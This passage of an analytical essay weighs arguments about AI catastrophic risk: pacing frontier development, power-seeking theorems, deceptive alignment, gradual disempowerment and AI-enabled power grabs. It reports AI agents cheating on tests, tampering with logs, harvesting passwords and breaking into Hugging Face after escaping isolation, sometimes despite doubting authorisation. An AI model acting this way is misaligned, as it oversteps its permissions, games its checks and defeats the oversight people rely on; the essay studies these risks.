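The events of 2026 are fairly good evidence for the first part of this reply. Agents cheated, broke out of their tests and tried to tamper with logs while they were still too weak to do irreversible harm, and companies changed their tests and training as a result. Behaviour has not steadily worsened as ability has grown, since some of the most capable models have the lowest rates of cheating. But Soares's claim concerns a level of ability that no system has reached, so a few years of good behaviour before that point would not refute him. Good behaviour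 also seems fragile, since how OpenAI's models behaved in the July test depended heavily on their instructions and software.

Christiano's reply also works only if the steps between systems are small enough that each system resembles the next. If software quality rose 100-fold between rounds of testing, experience with one system might be a poor guide to its successor.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

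If correction can't speed up enough, the alternative is to slow growth. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July 2026. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

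By September, Amodei thought it was necessary to pace frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He was also worried by the break-in at Hugging Face, which a group of AI agents had carried out. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That would leave time for only one or two corrections if each took six months.

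Amodei doesn't think a slowdown would have made sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models can cheat and deceive, so researchers can study those faults directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

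Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with employee-level access, which Anthropic immediately committed to allow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that the global talks might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

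Amodei gave more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety. He did not propose values for the thresholds.

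Both leading AI companies have already slowed down a little. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work. OpenAI paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

### Objections to the proposals

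One objection is that the waiting period is too short to matter. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. Four months is much less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, and less than a single six-month correction.

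Amodei's rule would have another benefit besides the delay, because companies could use the new model for safety work during the wait. Safety researchers would then have better AI than capability researchers for two or three months in every cycle, which would raise b and lower a. How much this helps depends on how well AI can do safety research.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei badly underestimates how long it would take to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that this would require many years of slower progress, even with AI helping on safety. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement almost unavoidable. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations, and would resume it, slowly, only if they failed. Congressman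 Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

Others doubt that AI companies should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to voluntary schemes, but Amodei's November proposals partly meet it, since they would make the rules compulsory and let regulators block a model.

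David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, writing that if Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, they can slow down whenever they like. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them to "go ahead" and to stop asking for antitrust exemptions, which he thinks would let them form a cartel. He also thinks product liability already gives them a reason to be careful. OpenAI's Sam Altman partly agreed, saying that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

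The recent delays show that a company can slow down on its own for a few weeks. A long delay is harder, because rivals would catch up. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by a single laboratory would change who was ahead without giving the world much more time. Liability also works poorly in the worst cases, because a company can't compensate people for a catastrophe it does not survive.

Countries seem unlikely to agree on a slowdown soon. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Even willing governments would have trouble checking that the others had slowed down. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have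 developed ways to verify arms treaties, but it took decades.

It is also unclear what a speed limit would limit. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to a pause. Software quality would be a poor basis for a legal limit because it does not measure ability or danger. Thresholds for particular dangerous abilities would work better, but regulators would need tests that a model could not pass by recognising them and behaving well only while being tested.

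Slowing AI development can also do harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and every month of delay may mean similar deaths. Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse the power to slow AI research by holding back every company except one it favours.

The broadest objection is that there will be time to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds, and that AI's large effects on society will take decades. It recommends that governments make society more resilient, and warns that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Slow change is plausible for jobs, schools and hospitals, which adopt new tools slowly. The argument is less reassuring about faults inside AI companies. The agents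 that attacked Hugging Face were running in a pre-release test, so slow public adoption gave no protection.

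## Whether an uncorrected fault could become irreversible harm

Most faults in AI systems do limited damage, even when the remedy comes late. The flattering version of ChatGPT gave people bad advice for a few days, and the break-ins of 2026 cost companies some private data and deleted records. The severity premise needs a reason why other faults would turn out differently. The usual one is that a sufficiently capable system might prevent people from repairing it:

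1. A system can be extremely capable and still have almost any goal, including one its developers never wanted.
2. Whatever the goal, the system will usually have a better chance of achieving it if it gains resources and nobody shuts it down.
3. A system far ahead of its overseers could succeed in this, and then nobody could correct it.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking. They advise readers to treat it as a reason to take the danger seriously, not as a proof. They cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is above 10 per cent.

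### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent. Bostrom defended it by treating intelligence as skill at working out how to reach a goal. On that definition, being intelligent favours no particular goal, just as being a good driver favours no particular destination.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a system would need a richer kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, including the ability to reflect on its own goals. They think such reflection would push it towards ethical consistency. Bales and colleagues answer that plenty of capable people have threatened large parts of humanity without any such change. Their reply is fair, but it shows only that high intelligence and dangerous goals can go together.

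How often high intelligence and harmful goals will occur together is a separate question from whether they can. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that safety depends on the goals future systems have, and that developers' intentions, training data and technical limits constrain those goals. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing is not a random sample of possible minds.

Training can produce goals that nobody wanted. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped, and kept collecting them even where there were no monsters.

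Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that small errors like this are not enough to support the argument. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. The argument requires a system that cares so little about people losing control of the world, or so much about something else, that it would accept that loss.

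Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to test millions of drugs. He put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it for the right moral reasons. He concludes that language models are much less likely to misread an instruction this badly than a system that follows a rigid formula.

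A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. OpenAI's agents continued the July break-in even though one of them had doubted that it was authorised. But breaking into a company to pass a test is far less harmful than giving everyone cancer, and some of the agents refused to take part. The incidents show that models sometimes knowingly overstep a limit to finish a task, but not that a model would do so however much harm it caused.

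### Why many different goals might favour power

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain subgoals help with a wide range of final goals. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or rent computers. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival.

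Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people with fears of this kind confuse intelligence with ambition. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that AI has no such history. This is a good reason not to expect machines to want power for its own sake, but it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which would seek power only to complete its task.

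LeCun argues that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would not be foolish enough to give it a goal like the robot's without safeguards. His argument is less reassuring because developers train their systems' goals instead of writing them directly, and because OpenAI's agents got past the isolation that was supposed to contain them.

Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power may be useful for many goals, that many systems may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The severity premise requires the third and strongest claim, but most arguments for instrumental convergence establish only the first.

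Some proposed subgoals are less convincing than others. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. If he is right, AI systems would be less likely to start an intelligence explosion on their own, though a company could still start one by telling its systems to do AI research.

All of this also assumes that AI systems will have goals. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people could, and should, build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. That may be possible, but companies have since built agents that work towards an objective for hours or days, because customers find them useful.

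### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals give a system reason to seek power. In a simplified version of the argument, a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose any of five others. If each of the six outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best meets the system's goal, keeping running is the better choice in five cases out of six.

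In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result. They considered every way of shuffling the rewards a system assigns to different outcomes, and showed that at least as many shuffles favour the option that keeps more outcomes open as favour the alternative.

Thorstad tests this reasoning by imagining Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Instead of shutting down, the system can enter Dreamland and move among its states, but it can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states and there are still five outcomes outside it, then by the same counting argument, the system will enter Dreamland in 20 cases out of 25. Developers could then solve the problem by telling their systems about Dreamland. More plausibly, an intelligent system would notice that the dream states are all much alike, in which case counting outcomes is a poor guide to its behaviour.

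He also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about a trained system. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could also have blackmailed or murdered her, but the number of possible crimes doesn't mean that person avoids them all by luck. Similarly, training, unlike shuffling, favours some values over others, though imperfectly.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, partly replies to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes, and of odds over outcomes, that a system can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, a system with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose it. But many positions can't be ranked this way.

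An example based on one of his proofs shows why. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, a system can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one to 50 per cent, leaving the others at about 17 per cent each.

| What the system cares about | Can rule out one outcome | Can raise one outcome to 50% |
|---|---|---|
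| Avoiding a single bad outcome | Avoids it every time | Avoids it 83% of the time |
| Getting a single good outcome | Gets it 33% of the time | Gets it 50% of the time |

Which position is better depends on the goal, so nobody could predict the system's choice without knowing something about what it wants.

Tarsney finds an important exception. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every system that tries to maximise the expected value of its outcomes. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. The theory predicts much less in a world full of strong rivals, where seizing power is risky and closes off other options. He also notes that one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. For example, if friends ordering pizza would all accept anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings.

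A system with unwanted goals therefore has little reason to risk a takeover if its lead is small, but an overwhelming lead makes a takeover attractive for a wide range of goals. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, so his result doesn't rule out training them to have values that would prevent a takeover.

### Whether capability brings power

Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems might gain enough power to cause a catastrophe. They might be far more skilled than people at things like inventing weapons or trading shares. There might be so many copies of them that they could prevail through numbers if they cooperated. Or people might hand power to them because they are useful, for example by letting them control military drones.

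Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that skill leads so easily to power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. They point out that modern humans owe theirs to knowledge and tools rather than to better brains than their ancestors had. They see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI with people using AI rather than with people working unaided.

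They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible in both areas. If they are right about persuasion, a superintelligence would find it hard to persuade people to release it from confinement.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but want to prevent that growth from giving AI systems more power. Companies can give each system only the access its job requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail long before anyone trusts them with much. If a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would switch it off and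 redesign it.

This kind of screening works best on faults that appear early. A system might behave well until it had enough power to stop anyone from interfering, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Developers can look inside a model, which gives them an advantage over someone trying to catch a human liar. But good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence now that models often detect when they are being tested.

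Competition may also weaken the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a person has to approve every action, either that person will start approving actions without checking them or a less safe rival will win the business. They expect the market to reward less extreme controls, and cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, outlasted Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise, which both took more risks. However, unsafe cars crash in public, so their makers are soon penalized. If an AI system hid its faults, its maker would not be penalized until much later.

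### How long people have to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electric power did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Electric power took about 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals are cautious because of experiences like the one with a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

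Recent figures support them on adoption. Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December 2026 show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

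Slow change in companies doesn't guarantee that people will foresee problems. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the popularity of AI companions and some harms of sycophantic chatbots surprised most observers. They add that other harms, such as AI manipulating elections, were widely predicted but have not happened. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first.

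In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said that his framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects the slowest stage, restructuring organisations around AI, to take decades, and says it has barely begun even in software engineering.

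This condition narrows the disagreement considerably, because the growth premise predicts rapid self-improvement. Narayanan's reassurance is also mainly about jobs, and employers could take decades to reorganise around a system that was already able to do serious damage.

### Whether skill in mathematics and code spreads

AI could become superhuman at improving AI without becoming superhuman at much else. Cunningham and colleagues model this by distinguishing narrow ability from broad ability. Only narrow ability has to improve for the feedback loop to keep running.

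In the model, narrow progress accelerates if the feedback effects add up to more than 1. Broad progress needs a higher total to accelerate if gains in software quality carry over less and less to other work. Suppose the feedback effects add up to 1.2, and each 1 per cent rise in software quality reduces the carry-over by 0.3 per cent. The total for broad ability is then 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9, so AI research would speed up while progress in most other work slowed down. These figures are illustrative, and Cunningham and colleagues say that narrow gains might eventually spill over.

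Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about this in 2008, argued in November 2026 that AI gains in mathematics and code probably would not spill over quickly into other work. He suspects that clever people are good at many things because their brains run many particular methods faster and more reliably, not because they know a few general tricks for learning. If so, AI that became superhuman in those two fields would not learn most other jobs much faster, and would still take decades to spread through the economy. As evidence, he points out that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI had made programmers much more productive. That evidence is still thin, since many firms have used coding agents for only about a year.

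Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, sees a similar limit within mathematics. He thinks proving theorems is different from inventing the concepts behind a new theory, and asks what score a machine could optimise to discover calculus or general relativity. He therefore expects major improvements in AI to keep depending on human ideas for the foreseeable future. His argument is a reason to doubt an endless explosion, but it gives less reason to doubt that AI will become dangerous, since an AI system could do enormous damage with methods people already know.

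The best recent evidence against Hanson comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

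A rise that large in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will take decades to learn other kinds of work. The skill did not necessarily come from mathematics and code, because companies may have trained their models separately for each kind of work, as Hanson would expect. People still did better on more than half the projects, and a freelance project has a clear brief and a finished product, unlike much of a manager's or nurse's work. The index measures what AI can do, not how many customers use it, so the rise is compatible with the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

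Hanson accepts that an AI system could upset the balance of power if it became far better than all others at the military and security side of coding. He is much less worried if many companies sell similar abilities. This exception matters for the severity premise because it implies that a narrow skill could be enough to cause serious harm, if the skill had military or security uses and one system had a long lead in it.

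### Acting before anyone has adopted the system

Slow adoption limits the damage a system can do through the jobs people give it, but it offers little protection against a system that breaks out of the company that built it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an AI system that attacks on its own.

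Their main answer to such attacks is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. Programs that search software for flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained a lot from these tools, partly because they know their own systems better than attackers do. The two authors don't expect the change to be painless, and think schools, hospitals and power grids need much more help.

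The incidents of 2026 partly support this answer. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, so a defence outside the laboratory worked when the laboratory's own monitoring had failed. But resilience depends on patches, which already lag behind the flaws that AI finds.

When OpenAI's agents gathered passwords, they were pursuing a convergent subgoal on a small scale. They did it only to pass a test, and no desire for power was needed for them to start.

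None of the incidents came close to a permanent takeover. The agents had little reason to keep their access once the test was over, though a system with a longer-lasting goal would have had one. For a permanent takeover, such a system would also have needed to keep copies of itself running on computers its developers didn't control, and those copies would have had to survive determined attempts to remove them.

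A system would need still more to become permanently independent of people. AI runs on chips and electricity, and people build the factories, repair the power stations and replace the broken parts. An AI system that was superhuman only at mathematics and code could shut down hospitals or banks, but it would have to persuade or force people to keep its hardware working, or wait until robots could do it. Independence therefore depends heavily on the breadth of AI's abilities, and Hanson's argument is most reassuring on this point. It is much less reassuring about an engineered virus, which could kill enormous numbers of people even if the system that designed it stopped running the next day.

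## Whether the risk depends on fast growth

Many critics of the superintelligence argument attack the premise of fast growth. If they are right, the argument fails, but its conclusion might still be true for other reasons. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power over their future. A group of people might use AI to seize power from everyone else, the spread of AI might make the world too complex for people to steer, or AI systems might seize power themselves. An intelligence explosion could make all three more likely, but none requires one by definition.

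Crossing the speed of growth with whether people correct the faults gives four cases.

| | People correct the faults | The faults persist |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | Benefits arrive early, but whoever controls the systems may gain unchecked power | Much stronger systems arrive with old faults, as the four premises describe |
| Slow growth | AI causes ordinary accidents, and people learn from them | People may gradually lose influence over companies, governments and culture |

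"Slow" growth here means growth without an intelligence explosion. AI could still improve as quickly as it has since 2023, which is very fast compared with most technologies.

The less dangerous slow growth is, the more a refutation of the growth premise would lower the estimated risk. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 30 per cent chance, and puts the chance of irreversible harm at 40 per cent with an explosion and 10 per cent without one. Their overall risk estimate is 19 per cent, and learning that no explosion is coming would lower it to 10 per cent. If they had put the risk without an explosion at 1 per cent, the same news would lower their estimate from about 13 per cent to 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but two people who agree completely about the growth models could differ in this way.

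### Losing influence one step at a time

Paul Christiano gave a well-known account of slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual picture, in which a powerful AI system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

The first half of his account concerns goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can find the message most likely to make Bob vote for Alice, but it can't show whether electing her would help create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes this difference more important because it can try enormous numbers of strategies for any goal that can be scored.

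Christiano gives the example of a city that judges an AI-run police service by the number of reported crimes. At first the service improves the figures by preventing crime. Later, discouraging people from reporting crimes becomes easier. The city adds a survey of how safe people feel, which works until the service learns to create a false sense of security. Christiano expects repairs like this to succeed for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to repair. They then hand that job to AI as well, and its work must also be judged by a score.

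ChatGPT's users complained about its flattery within days. People with a false sense of security would not complain in the same way, and in Christiano's story they would also be getting richer for some time. Most people might never agree that things had gone wrong.

The second half of Christiano's argument concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to score well. Testing whether it seems honest and helpful may only teach it to seem so. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He saw one reason for hope in the fact that training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire the right aims before it was capable enough to fake them.

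If influence-seeking systems did spread, he expected them to behave well for as long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automation. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then cause some systems to fail, and those failures would set off others, so the catastrophe could be sudden even if AI had improved slowly for years. This is a reasonable worry because the market for AI is concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' paid use of language models through direct software connections. A fault in one company's models could therefore affect many firms at once.

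Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of control that doesn't depend on AI systems secretly seeking power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. If AI can do the work, collect the revenue and fight the wars, the government can prosper without those people.

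Each step towards that point looks sensible to whoever takes it. A firm that keeps slower and more expensive human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and an official who makes every decision personally falls behind. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but firms that profit from automation can spend some of the profits to influence the state and public opinion.

People would probably compete with other people using AI before they competed with AI alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers the case where people using AI work more efficiently than unaided people but produce work that reflects human values less well. Important work could then drift away from what people want even while a person was still nominally doing it.

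In both accounts the harm is a side effect, since nobody sets out to make people powerless. Much of the harm comes from interactions among many systems and users, so a developer could test each model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

### Whether societies would notice and resist

The main objection is that people resist technologies that ruin their lives. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the accounts of gradual loss include feedback that worsens the harm but omit feedback that would slow it. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the rural workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many of the workers under threat are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

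He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union's strong employment protection might absorb some of the shock, and China's ruling party can control how companies deploy AI. If countries choose different rules, some may avoid the mistakes of others.

These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but they are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. The writers had bargaining power in 2023 because the studios could not yet make films without them. Voting does not depend on anyone's labour in the same way, so elections might remain effective for longer, provided that voters could still tell what was happening and officials still controlled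 the government's operations.

Competition can also hurt a country that restricts AI. Christiano expected some states to do so and then fall behind economically and militarily. Suppose two economies start at the same size, but one grows at 2 per cent a year because it restricts AI and the other grows at 5 per cent. After 20 years the second is nearly 80 per cent larger. Countries already live beside much richer neighbours without copying their laws, so a country might tolerate the economic gap alone, but it would find a similar gap in weapons much harder to accept.

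Armies might also notice too late that humans are losing control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink in small steps that nobody detects until commanders have given up their authority. Christiano imagined military leaders discovering this when they issued an order and nothing obeyed it. Researchers don't yet have a formal definition of gradual disempowerment or a way to measure it, though slow growth would at least give them time to develop both.

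Jedlička expects the future to branch in many directions and does not conclude that everything will turn out well. He thinks fear of superintelligence could cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any superintelligence exists. Such an upheaval might stop people from handing over more control, but it might also be the kind of crisis in which Christiano expected automated systems to fail together.

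### Power from systems that work as intended

Fast growth could be dangerous even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Chan and colleagues observe that checks on power, whether between countries or branches of government, work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. An intelligence explosion might give one company or state that ability.

The speed of growth matters because faster growth makes leads larger. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and both speed up tenfold. The rival is still six months behind, but that gap now equals five years of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, for example in cyberspace, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent it. People with secret access to a company's best system could also use it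 to influence key decision-makers.

In the longer run, a ruler who automated the state would need fewer people's cooperation. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials sometimes leak documents or resign, but obedient AI systems would do none of these things. This route to power doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because a government could replace its soldiers and officials slowly.

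The risk that someone uses AI to seize power is a separate argument from the one with four premises. Somebody intends to gain the power and the AI helps as designed, so the harm is not a side effect. Making AI more obedient, the usual remedy for side effects, may make this risk worse, because a perfectly obedient system is more useful to a would-be dictator than one that sometimes refuses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats "human takeover" as a challenge of its own and rejects the view that everything will be fine once AI is aligned. Its proposals include spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and making sure that many parties keep access to the best AI. However, wider access also gives more people the means to design a dangerous virus.

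A concentration of power need not be catastrophic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone predicting permanent harm has to explain how the power would become harmful and why courts, elections or rivals would fail to correct it. Competition is part of an explanation. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), those who don't prioritise gaining power tend to lose influence to those who do, which could lead to catastrophe even with aligned AI. However, Chan and colleagues note that rivals might copy the leader's technology fast enough to preserve the balance of power, and that AI could strengthen defence more than attack in some areas.

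### Noah Smith's case that the explosion debate matters little

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, published Naam's sceptical estimate of the self-improvement loop in September 2026. He wrote in the introduction that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not an explosion happened first. In November he developed this into an argument that people were having the wrong debate.

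He pointed out that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems no human mathematician had been able to solve, and that nobody considers this an intelligence explosion. If that pace continues, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He therefore sees no obvious reason why an explosion would be more dangerous than current progress, or even easy to tell apart from it.

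He also thinks people can do little about an explosion if one is possible. Halving the pace of progress would delay it, for example from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one. Alignment research might keep up with steady progress, but he expects it to fall behind immediately in an explosion.

Smith is right that disproving an intelligence explosion would not make AI safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without one. In August, in his introduction to Fist and Khan's guest post *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Smith wrote that there was a substantial chance that AI would kill most people on Earth within a decade or two by designing viruses. That could happen even if AI progress is steady.

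His claim that speed makes little difference to the danger is much less convincing. Faster growth leaves less time for repairs and makes a six-month lead worth more. Christiano wrote in 2019 that fast progress would make both halves of his story worse, and that with fast enough progress the failure would happen inside an AI laboratory instead of across society. Voters, journalists and striking workers can't respond to a failure they don't know about. He now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

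The steady progress Smith describes also leaves a gap between what AI can do and what it changes. In July he wrote in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that most people used AI daily but still lived much as before, and that long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier. While that gap lasts, people have time to see how AI affects schools, courts and workplaces before they depend on it. A sudden leap in ability could shorten that time, although slow adoption might preserve some of it.

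Smith also undervalues delay. He joked that two to five extra years would be good for seeing loved ones and trying new restaurants. But in August he had suggested that slowing down could allow time to improve security around biology laboratories, which would still be useful if an intelligence explosion came later. Delay helps less with faults that appear only during the explosion, and his pessimism about alignment research is easier to defend there.

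A slowdown could also target just the intelligence explosion. Fist and Khan discuss pacing as a way to slow progress towards fully automated AI research rather than all AI progress. A compulsory wait between generations of AI, like the one Amodei wants, would slow the feedback loop, but in Gould and Bostock's model a 60-day wait would not delay superintelligence by much.

The expected speed also affects when governments have to act. With steady progress, they could pass a law, see how it worked and amend it. Chan and colleagues think an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare their responses in advance, including what evidence should trigger them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power should also be made early, because people are more likely to accept them before they know who will come out ahead.
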